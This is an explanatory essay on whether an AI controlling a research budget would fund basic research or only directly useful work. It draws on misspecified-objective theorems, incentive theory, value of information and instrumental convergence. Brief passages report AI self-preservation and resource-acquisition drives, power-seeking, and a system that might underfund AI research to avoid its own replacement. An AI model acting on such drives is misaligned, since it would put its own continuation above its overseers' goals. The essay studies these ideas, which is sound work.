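# Would an AI told to improve human lives fund broad basic research or take the direct path?

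## The question and the ideas it rests on

Basic research is research done to understand something, with no application in view. Governments, universities and charities have long funded some of it alongside work on medicines, crops and machines, but have never agreed on how much to spend on it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now relevant to that disagreement because AI systems write code, propose hypotheses, run experiments and, in at least one laboratory, decide how to spend part of a research budget. If such a system controlled all of the money and was told to improve human lives, it might spend everything on work with a clear use, or it might also fund wide-ranging research whose use nobody can yet name.

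Suppose an AI system controls a yearly research budget of 100 units, which could be money, computing time or hours of laboratory staff time. Its instruction is to increase the number of years that people live in good health. Malaria vaccine trials and work on cheaper dialysis machines clearly fit that instruction. Number theory, deep-sea ecology and particle physics fit it less clearly, since their results may take decades to matter to a patient, if they ever do. Should the system give any of the 100 units to these fields?

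### Terms

The system's stated goal is the objective it receives in words or as a score, in this case to increase healthy years. Its principals are the people who give it that goal and on whose behalf it acts. They also care about many things the goal leaves out, perhaps including fairness, the survival of whales, or the age of the universe.

A system takes the direct path if it puts research effort only into work that foreseeably contributes to the stated goal. A diverse agenda spreads effort over many fields and approaches, including some with no foreseeable use. What counts as foreseeable depends on who is judging. If a very capable system worked out that microbes from a deep-sea vent were likely to yield a new antibiotic, it could fund an expedition there and still be on the direct path, even if the ecologists on the ship saw no medical use in the trip. Funding for deep-sea ecology is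 therefore not enough to tell which policy the system is following.

Something has instrumental value if it is worth having as a means to something else, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. A dialysis machine has only instrumental value. Knowledge of how whales navigate might help engineers one day, but many people would be glad to have it even if it never helped anyone, so for them it also has final value. Instrumentalisation occurs when a funder, whether a health ministry or an AI, treats research only as a means to a stated goal and so stops funding whatever does not visibly serve that goal.

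Healthy years of life are themselves a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. The principals wanted better lives but asked for healthy years because statisticians can count them. Counting those years takes a long time, so a system would probably base its month-to-month decisions on earlier measures, such as clinical trial results. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give an example from battery research in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. Software can generate candidate materials for a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that ions move through, and optimise them for almost any property a chemist specifies. But a good battery also has to be stable where its materials meet, cheap to manufacture and possible to recycle. If the chemist specifies only conductivity, the software optimises for that and leaves out the other requirements.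 Bisht and colleagues connect this with the "McNamara fallacy", in which an institution measures what is easy to measure, disregards the rest, and eventually assumes that the rest does not matter.

A system's horizon is how far into the future it counts the results of its choices. The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before acting. For example, a pilot study that costs 2 units can be well worth running if it might prevent a 40-unit trial of a useless drug.

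The system in the example resembles tools that scientists already use, but is more powerful. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, sorts these tools into four overlapping groups. Specialised systems do one job, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Assistants search literature or analyse data when a researcher asks them to. Agents break a large objective into smaller ones and work through them over an extended period, often with several sub-agents that criticise one another's output. Hybrid systems join this kind of software to robots that carry out physical experiments. Here, a research agent means a language model with tools that runs in a loop and carries out research tasks with little supervision. Jedlička argues that such agents can reduce the scientist's role to defining the objective, prompting the system and watching over it. The system with 100 units decides even more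 for itself, since its principals define only the broadest objective and let it choose the fields.

### Measuring the spread of a budget

Disputes about diversity are easier to follow with a number attached. Counting the fields that receive money is a poor measure, because a token grant counts for as much as a major programme. A better one starts from Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory that measures how evenly a total is spread over its parts. If field *i* receives a share pᵢ of the budget, the entropy is

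H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all fields that receive anything. The unit is the nat. The effective number of fields is the exponential of this entropy, e^H.

Suppose the system gives 70 units to one field, 20 to another and 10 to a third. The three terms of the sum are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80 nats. The effective number is about 2.2, which means the budget is as diverse as an even split over slightly more than two fields. An even split over four fields has an entropy of 1.39 nats and an effective number of 4.

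| Shares of the budget (per cent) | Fields with any money | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 70, 20, 10 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 1.39 | 4.0 |

The budget with three token grants shows why the measure is useful, since that budget funds four fields but is barely more diverse than a budget that funds one. Taking the exponential also makes the scale easy to read. If every field in the 70–20–10 budget split evenly into two new ones, the effective number would double, from 2.2 to about 4.5.

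That last property is also a weakness, since the result depends on how the fields are divided. Money listed under "medicine" counts as one field, but the same money listed separately under cardiology and oncology counts as up to two. The formula also doesn't account for how different the fields are. If 100 units are split evenly among four branches of cancer research, the score is 4, the same as if they were split evenly among cancer research, number theory, ecology and particle physics.

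A budget can therefore be diverse without funding much basic research, and vice versa. A system that divided its 100 units equally among five diseases would have an effective number of 5 but still be on the direct path. Describing its policy properly requires both the effective number of fields and the share of the budget that goes to work with no foreseeable use.

### Three separate questions

People who ask whether an AI would neglect basic research often run three questions together:

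- Would neglecting basic research defeat the stated goal itself?
- Would neglect serve the stated goal, but lose something that people value and did not state?
- What do today's trained systems in fact choose?

Some invented figures help to separate them. Suppose a budget spent entirely on the direct path adds 10 million healthy years of life over ten years and 50 million over fifty, while a budget with 10 units of basic research adds 9 million over ten years and 55 million over fifty. A system that neglects basic research then defeats its own goal if its horizon is fifty years. With a ten-year horizon, it would take the direct path and be right to do so by its own measure. Whether the real figures look anything like these depends on how science works, and the history of science provides evidence about that.

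Now suppose the mixed budget adds only 49 million healthy years over fifty years, one million fewer than the direct path. The direct path then serves the goal better, and a system that takes it has understood its instructions correctly. Its principals might still have given up those million years for the knowledge the mixed budget would have produced. Some people would call that a terrible trade, and others would accept it if fewer healthy years were lost. More evidence about vaccines cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how much the knowledge is worth compared with healthy years.

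Neither set of figures shows what a particular model would do with the money. A trained model's tendencies come from the text it learned from and the answers its developers rewarded, so it won't necessarily work out the best budget and adopt it. It might fund number theory because human funders do, or ignore it because trial results are easier to score. Finding out requires observing what such models do.

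It is easy to mistake evidence on one of these matters for evidence on another. Historical evidence that many treatments grew out of basic research gives a capable system a reason to fund such research, but it doesn't show that any existing model would. Even if today's models turned out to spread money widely, a stronger system trained harder towards a single score might not.

### How much research AI already directs

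No AI system controls a national science budget, but the question is practical because AI already leads a measurable share of AI research and development. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which came out of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines this as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the estimate, which accompanied Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By the same method, the share had been under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models,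 which makes it a less than ideal source, but grading alone would be unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done the one outside check on the pace of this work. It spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI accounts for much of the difference. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take a good part of this on trust.

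Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published figures that point to heavier human involvement. According to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Some weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors. The two statements are compatible, since a tool can greatly speed up a team that still steers it.

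All of these figures concern how research gets done, and there is less evidence about choosing what to research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test that took difficult moments in real research sessions and compared Claude's idea of the next step with a human researcher's. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article presents the test as a measure of whether Claude could pick a better step, but it describes the first score as the rate at which Claude matched the human's judgment, so it is unclear whether 64% is how often Claude agreed with the researcher or how often it did better. Under either reading, Claude was choosing a next step within a project that someone else had picked.

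The closest thing to the system with 100 units is at Google DeepMind. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that agents there now control part of the laboratory's computing budget and use it to choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model. The laboratory has not disclosed how large that part is. The agents choose only within one field and for a purpose that people set in advance. Similarly, Bisht and colleagues find that in the best-known cases of AI discovery in the natural sciences, human researchers still specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. They regard choosing a problem as a different kind of activity from solving one, because it involves judgments of significance, feasibility and need that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. They exempt mathematics from their criticism of autonomous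 systems, since a proof checker can check within seconds whether a result is right.

Research funders have begun to prepare for such agents, but so far they have mostly worried about other problems. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the lab's researchers and engineers, treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for funders. Even a funder that could tell whether every result was true would still have to decide which results were worth looking for.

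### The competing views

Writers disagree about how the system would spend its 100 units. Some expect it to take the direct path, because a goal that does not mention curiosity gives it no reason to fund curiosity. Others expect a capable system to fund substantial basic research, because it would recognise that it cannot predict which knowledge its goal will require. A more radical view is that pursuing any fixed goal, however cleverly, misses the best discoveries, because the steps that lead to them rarely resemble the end result. Sceptics about prediction hold that the wording of a goal settles very little and that the choice will depend on details of training that nobody yet understands well. Still others would have humans choose the research questions, whatever the models preferred.

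## The case that it would take the direct path

An AI system could stop funding basic research without being biased against it. Money spent on particle physics can't be spent on malaria trials, and if the goal counts only healthy years, the physics has to add enough of them to justify its cost. People who expect the direct path doubt that it usually could. They argue that a stated goal leaves out much of what the people who set it value, that work with measurable results crowds out other work, and that developers train models heavily on tasks with quick answers. Some also hold that understanding is valuable for its own sake, so losing it would matter even if the system served its goal perfectly.

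### Values left out of the goal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the basic problem in a short comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and people who care about one of those variables may hate the result. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

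If the AI's objective depends only on healthy years, it would spend nothing on studying whale navigation unless that research also improved health, because the money would always do more for the objective elsewhere.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this idea into a mathematical model. A person cares about L attributes of the world, such as health, understanding and fairness, and is better off with more of any of them. Because resources are limited, the attributes cannot all increase indefinitely. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person can change the world only through a machine, whose objective depends on J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The machine changes the world step by step to score higher on this objective, which nobody ever revises.

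Their first theorem is that if this process settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in its objective. That would improve the objective, so the state could not have been final.

A small example shows the effect on a budget of 100 units. Let h be spending on health and u be spending on understanding, and suppose the principals' true value is

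V = √h + √u

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since four times the money brings only twice the value. The principals do best with an even split, which gives a value of 14.1. But suppose the system's score counts only √h.

| Health | Understanding | The system's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
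| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The system spends everything on health, and true value falls to 10. The last step, moving the final unit from understanding to health, is the most wasteful because it raises the score by only 0.05 but lowers true value by 0.95.

The damage can also take a long time to appear. Suppose the system took over a budget with 20 units for health and 80 for understanding, and moved one unit a year towards health. True value would rise for 30 years, until the split was even, and then fall for the next 50. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in an example about a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only two of these four. Whichever two it included, optimisation eventually did more harm than good.

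A second theorem covers cases where the loss has no limit. It requires, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute has diminishing returns. It also requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. When both requirements are met, optimisation eventually takes the person's well-being below any given level. The budget example doesn't fit the second requirement well. Its loss has a limit, because spending cannot go below zero and the worst the system can do to cosmology is give it none of the 100 units.

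A more capable system might make matters worse. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that score only outcomes, not actions. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed objective of this kind will cause a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions.

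Marklund and colleagues measure this information in bits. The instruction "improve human lives" has 19 characters, or 152 bits in a common encoding. Training data adds far more, but they count that too and argue that their results still apply to objectives learned from data. Their theorem concerns catastrophes much worse than the closure of a physics department, so it is only indirect evidence about research budgets. It does suggest why a clumsy funder might leave some money for physics by accident, while a very competent one would find and redirect all of it. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable outcomes, much as the slow-moving system above would have done well if it had stopped after 30 years.

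The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's generalisation is less obvious when a system only has to bring variables to plausible values instead of maximising them. If the goal were to add 5 million healthy years and 60 units were enough, the other 40 would be free for other purposes. However, the system would have no reason to spend them on cosmology, and might spend them on duplicate trials to make sure it met its target. Another post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, argues that extreme values are likely only when the system knows its environment perfectly. Uncertainty is a good reason to spread money over several routes to better health, but not to fund something that would not affect health under any of the system's hypotheses.

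A better reply is that the theorems require an objective that is both incomplete and fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider cases where the machine or the objective is less rigid. If the machine must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, gains on its objective can be real gains for the person. This is hard to arrange for the whole world but fairly easy for a budget, since the principals can let the system reallocate health money and forbid it to change any other spending. That would protect fields that already have funding, but it wouldn't help new ones.

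The principals can also revise the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can produce steady improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources, the objective always covers what the person cares about most at the margin, and the world changes slowly enough for people to react. The last condition is hard to meet in research, because a system can move money between fields in a year, but the medical harm from closing a field might not appear for decades. Principals who valued cosmology only for its eventual uses might notice the loss far too late, although anyone who valued it for its own sake would notice the empty observatories at once.

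Russell (2022) argues more generally in *If We Succeed* that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a Go board. He therefore considers it a mistake to build machines that pursue fixed objectives, and would have machines remain uncertain about what people want.

### When only some results are measurable

Economists found a related problem in how employers pay people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers workers who have several tasks, only some of which produce results that the employer can measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and more time teaching the basic skills in the test. Some teachers might also cheat, as one in Greenville,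 South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task. Effort is costly, and the cost of an extra hour rises as the worker does more. Higher pay for one task can therefore draw effort away from another. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. The best rate of pay for measured results is then

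B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

divided by a positive term that accounts for risk. B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ describes how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ how quickly the cost of the unmeasured task rises with effort on that task.

Suppose B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 4. If the two tasks do not compete, C₁₂ is zero and the expression equals 3, so the employer should reward measured results. The expression falls to 1 when C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, and to zero when C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.75. In that last case the employer should pay nothing extra for measured results, even though those results are valuable.

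The effect is strongest when the worker can shift effort freely between tasks. The worker then puts all their effort into the measured task if it carries any reward, however small. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a building contractor whose work is worthless without some care that the homeowner cannot measure. The best contract pays the contractor a fixed sum, with no bonus for things the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time.

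A research budget resembles this extreme case because money can be moved from ecology to clinical trials without effort. Under the model, ecology would get nothing if the system's score depended even slightly on trial results and not at all on ecology. Bisht and colleagues' battery example has the same structure, since the chemist's software optimises conductivity without accounting for whether the battery can be recycled.

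Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory fits some patterns in how companies pay people. In fast food, franchise owners keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. According to the theory, such a bonus would lead managers to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to the company. Other explanations are possible, and the pattern is not a direct test of the theory.

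Fixed pay, the remedy for workers, does not carry over well to AI systems. It works in the model because people are willing to do some work anyway and will divide their time as their employer asks if the split makes no difference to them. A simple optimiser acts only to raise its score, so without a score it has nothing to optimise. Language models are in between because they also respond to instructions and have habits from their training.

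Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies is easier to apply to research funding. They find that an employer with two workers should give the most measurable tasks to one and the least measurable to the other, so that strong rewards for the first cannot distract the second. A research funder could set aside 10 units for a person or system whose evaluation does not depend on health results. This would protect basic research, but only because someone decided in advance to keep that money from the system with the health goal.

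### Training on tasks with quick answers

A third argument concerns how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward if it does well, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned the reward. This training is easiest when a program can check the answer. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, note that software can often verify answers in mathematics and coding, but that scientific reasoning includes skills that are harder to grade, such as handling uncertainty and separating cause from correlation.

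A model trained on many tasks with quick rewards might favour projects that resemble those tasks, with a clear target and a measurable result within days. A thirty-year survey of deep-sea sediments has neither, so if that tendency were strong enough, the model could neglect such surveys even when its instructions gave it every reason to fund them.

Developers can indeed grade some answers more easily than others, and Thais and colleagues give good examples of systems that reach a checkable target but miss its purpose. One is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts which crystal structures are stable. According to materials scientists they cite, many of the materials it proposed are neither possible to make nor useful. Another example is research agents that optimise for acceptance at conferences. But people picked the poor target in both cases, so these examples do not show that training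 on checkable tasks leads a model to prefer checkable research.

That further step is a conjecture, and it could turn out to be true in two ways. The less worrying one is that models simply become better at checkable work. METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving was, after all, for well-specified tasks. If a model can do ten times as much in drug screening as in field ecology with the same resources, moving money to drug screening may be sensible.

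The other possibility is that training changes what a model tends to choose, even where it has no special skill. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, offers some support for this. It says that training a model to show even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. For instance, a model that learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping the person. If so, years of rewards for quick answers could affect how a model funds research. But this is the developers' current understanding, and their example doesn't involve research funding. Models are also trained on a great deal of human writing that praises curiosity, which might incline them towards basic research.

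Even if the conjecture is right, it doesn't quite predict the direct path. Results in number theory are very easy to check, yet much of the field has no foreseeable use. A model that favors checkable work might therefore spend far too much on pure mathematics and almost nothing on ecology or long clinical trials. Its agenda would be narrow, but it would hardly be applied research. Mathematicians might not welcome it either. In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists complained that AI companies were treating famous problems as benchmarks when the real goal was understanding.

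### Understanding as an end in itself

So far, the lost research has mattered because the principals happened to value it. Thais and colleagues, however, describe science as inherently valuable and argue that its fields share the aim of human understanding. Understanding something requires grasping how it works, including why it happens and what would have happened under different conditions, so correct predictions are not enough. AlphaFold, their example, predicts the shapes of proteins but does not explain why they fold that way. In their view, even an oracle that answered every question correctly would not be doing science.

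They propose a new field, scientific alignment, to make AI systems serve this aim. Its technical part would build five norms into the systems. People should be able to trace a conclusion back to its evidence, check it against nature and reason about it for themselves. The conclusion should fit with existing knowledge, or the system should openly flag the conflict. The system should also state accurately how uncertain the conclusion is. The other part concerns institutions such as peer review, research funding and the training of young scientists.

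The technical norms would do little to prevent the direct path, because they govern how to do research, not which research to do. A system could follow all five and still study only malaria. The institutional part is more relevant. Thais and colleagues worry that research will drift towards problems that suit AI, and they claim that AI systems are incapable of the kind of curiosity that has led people to unexpected breakthroughs. But this is a reason to protect curiosity as a means to breakthroughs, and a system told to improve human lives could take that reason into account without being curious.

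The aim of science also doesn't determine what society should pay for. A health ministry has no reason to fund chess just because the aim of chess is checkmate. Anyone who argues that the system should give up healthy years for understanding has to show that understanding is worth that much to people, including those who will never read a scientific paper.

Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, calls something epistemically final if its value as knowledge is not merely a means to some further kind of knowledge. Boge's candidates are truth, knowledge and understanding, and which takes priority depends on the research context. Other virtues of a theory, such as simplicity or accurate prediction, are epistemically instrumental because they help people reach one of those three.

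Boge then distinguishes between conscious and inadvertent misalignment. The conscious kind occurs when researchers knowingly give a system an objective that serves only an instrumental value in their field and neglects the final one. AlphaFold2 is Boge's example. Biologists want to know which forces determine a protein's shape, how the protein folds so quickly, and how to work out its shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold2 solves only the last of these. Its training objective mainly measures how far the predicted positions of atoms are from the real ones, and no part of it rewards information about the folding mechanism.

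Boge does not find this very troubling. AlphaFold2 still produced a great deal of knowledge, and one later experiment suggests it may even have learned something about the energy of different structures, which is closer to a mechanism. Boge is more worried about inadvertent misalignment, in which an objective departs from the final value without anyone intending it.

The same distinction applies to the 100 units. Principals who ask for healthy years, knowing that this will end funding for cosmology, have made a choice that others can dispute. The worry about instrumentalisation is stronger when principals ask a system to improve human lives and find ten years later that the observatories have closed, because they never made that choice and nobody had the chance to object.

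Boge's paper leaves open whether people value understanding for its own sake or for its practical uses. Even if understanding is the end point of inquiry, it may matter only because it eventually helps people live better.

How much the direct path would lose depends on the answer. The earlier example gave health and understanding equal weight. More generally, let

V = √h + w√u

where w is the weight on understanding. The best budget then spends w² units on understanding for every unit on health, and its value is 10√(1 + w²), compared with 10 for the direct path. With a weight of 1, the direct path loses 29% of the possible value. With a weight of 0.5, the best budget gives understanding 20 units and the direct path loses about 11%. With a weight of 0.2, understanding should get just under 4 units, and the direct path loses only 2%. Someone who values knowledge a little for its own sake can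 therefore agree with every step of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof and still think that the direct path is nearly right.

### Reading the instruction for its intent

An instruction to improve human lives is broader than one to increase healthy years. Many people would say that knowing the age of the universe, or living in a society that tries to find out, makes their lives better. If the system reads the instruction this way, understanding is part of the stated goal, and the argument from omitted values no longer applies to it.

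The system would still have to guess how much weight understanding deserves, but even a poor guess could help a lot. Suppose the true weight is 1 and the system assumes 0.2. It then gives understanding just under 4 units, and the true value is 11.8, which recovers more than two-fifths of what the direct path would have lost. This result depends on the first few units doing the most good. In some fields, such as particle physics, they might do none, because a half-built accelerator can't produce any data.

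Current models are also more likely than the optimisers in these theorems to look for the intention behind an instruction. Askell and colleagues say that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following", and that they want Claude to care about people's deeper interests and intentions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* tells models to follow the "letter and spirit" of instructions from those with authority over them. It also says that agents given vague instructions have to fill in the details themselves while controlling side effects. The forum post *Alignment is proven tractable* argues that language models already behave roughly this way. In its example, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog has gone to, and the model works out that it should send the child to the parents.

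This is a serious objection to any argument that assumes an AI system will take instructions too literally, but it is weaker as a prediction about research budgets. A model can spot a white lie about a dog by recognising something nearly every adult knows, but adults disagree about how to balance funding between cosmology and malaria. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document. They wrote it for Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. A system built to allocate research money might well be specialised.

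Some of the published principles come close to valuing inquiry. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, for example, lists "Seek the truth together." But a commitment to truth in conversation doesn't determine how many vaccine trials to give up for a new telescope. Telling someone the truth about distant galaxies costs a model's operator almost nothing, while the telescope might cost as much as several trials.

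Following intent could even lead to the direct path. A health agency that tells the system to increase healthy years may mean exactly that, because another part of government is responsible for astronomy. A system that followed the agency's intent perfectly would then spend all 100 units on health. If every funder gave its system an equally narrow job, basic research could lose its funding even though every system did what its funder intended.

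## The case that a capable system would pay for basic research

Even a system that aims only to give people more healthy years has to find out which drugs work, why promising trials fail and what causes the diseases it is trying to prevent. Some of that knowledge may come from fields that don't look medical. People who expect a capable system to fund basic research think it would pay for a broad range of knowledge because it can't tell in advance what it will need. They don't assume that it would be curious or share its principals' love of knowledge.

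### What information is worth

Suppose a drug has a 60% chance of working. A trial costs 40 units and leads to a treatment worth 100 units if the drug works and nothing if it doesn't. Running the trial straight away gains 20 units on average. If a pilot study could first show for certain whether the drug works, the system would run the trial only when it was going to succeed. It would then gain 60 units 60% of the time, an average of 36 units before subtracting the cost of the pilot. The pilot's information is therefore worth 16 units, so the system should run the pilot if it costs 2 units.

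Information is valuable to such a system only if it might change a decision. If the drug had a 99% chance of working, the same pilot would be worth only 0.4 units, because it would prevent a wasted trial one time in a hundred.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result about this in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. An agent has to choose one of several acts, and how well each act turns out depends on which of several hypotheses is true. Let P(Hᵢ) be the agent's probability for hypothesis *i*, and let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act *j* if that hypothesis is true. If the agent chooses now, its expected utility is

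maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

Now suppose the agent can first run a free experiment with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. Its expected utility becomes

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The only important change is the position of the "max". With the experiment, the agent can pick the best act for each result instead of one act to cover every possible result. A sum of maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, so the experiment can't lower expected utility. It raises expected utility unless one act is best whatever the result.

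Others had reached the same idea earlier. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left an unpublished proof that appeared decades later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931. In one of her examples, a photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town the next day, and the trip will pay only if the weather is fine. A free forecast can't make the photographer worse off on average, since the photographer can ignore it.

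This theorem applies only when the cost of learning is negligible, and it sets no minimum on how much the information is worth. It gives the system a reason to read every published paper on cosmology, if reading them uses almost none of its budget, but no reason to build a telescope. If other funders were still paying for telescopes, the system could read their results for free and spend its own 100 units on clinical trials, but it couldn't do this if it controlled all the money.

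The proof has other conditions too. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the proof's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines its assumptions. One is that observing something does not change how well the available acts turn out. An expedition that counted a rare fish by netting it could violate that assumption.

### Knowledge as a useful subgoal

Good's theorem is about one decision, but a system that runs for decades makes many. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that this gives rational systems with almost any goal some of the same subgoals. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible would try to get more computing power, money for chess books and tutors, and better search algorithms. The robot has to discover and install a more efficient algorithm only once and then benefits from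 it for as long as it runs, so it should look for one early.

Omohundro's 2007 talk *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* lists four drives of self-improving systems: efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources, and creativity. Creativity means searching for new ways to increase utility, and Omohundro expects it to matter most when goals are open-ended. The drive to acquire resources could lead even a chess machine to work on nuclear fusion and space exploration, especially if it had a long time horizon. "Improve human lives" is a far more open-ended goal than chess, so the argument should apply more strongly to it.

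Omohundro also argues that a rational system moves resources around until the last unit it spends on each use contributes equally to its goal. He calls this the resource balance principle and applies it even to effort spent on mathematical theorems. Number theory would therefore receive money until one more unit for it added no more healthy years than one more unit for vaccines. If even the first unit for number theory added less, number theory would get nothing. Omohundro also says that memories serve only to improve later decisions, so a rational system has no use for the memory of an experience that will never recur.

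The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument. Tarsney (2025) quotes a definition of convergent instrumental goals in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* These are goals that improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Information and greater intelligence are common examples.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the last step of that definition because a thing can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether AI systems would seize power over humanity, and funding a physics department is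 hardly comparable to robbing a bank. But a system could likewise accept that physics would eventually save lives and still refuse to fund it if that meant letting patients die this year.

Salib (2026) argues in *AI will not want to self improve* that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, since the improved version would threaten the original in much the same way that smarter-than-human AI threatens people. If so, a system might underfund AI research, the one field that could speed up all the others, because that research might produce the system's replacement.

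Tarsney finds some truth in instrumental convergence but proves a limit on what it can predict. Tarsney represents complete ignorance about an agent's goals by imagining that they are drawn at random. Power is then useful for most goals, and Tarsney counts information as a form of power. But it's often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Knowledge of earthquakes and knowledge of protein folding, for example, help with different goals. Convergence is therefore a reason to expect the system to value knowledge in general, but it doesn't determine which fields the system would fund or how much money each would get.

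### How far ahead the system looks

Suppose a programme of basic research costs 10 units now and has a 5% chance of producing something, perhaps a new kind of microscope, that makes the whole 100-unit yearly budget 20% more productive from year 15 onwards. Success would be worth 20 units a year, so the expected gain is 1 unit a year from then on.

Whether that justifies the cost depends on the system's horizon and on its discount rate, which is how quickly later gains lose value in its calculations. At a discount rate of 3%, a unit received next year counts as 1/1.03 of a unit received today, a unit in two years as 1/1.03², and so on. With a discount rate of *r* and a horizon of *T* years, the programme is worth

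Σ 1/(1 + r)ᵗ

where *t* runs from 15 to *T*.

| Horizon | Value with no discounting | Value at 3% | Value at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 years | 11.0 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| 50 years | 36.0 | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| 100 years | 86.0 | 20.3 | 9.9 |

A system with a 10-year horizon should reject the programme, however intelligent it is, because every benefit arrives too late to count. With a 50-year horizon, the programme is an excellent investment without discounting, a good one at a 3% discount rate and a bad one at 5%, with break-even at about 4.3%. At 5%, the system would need a horizon of 109 years to recover its 10 units.

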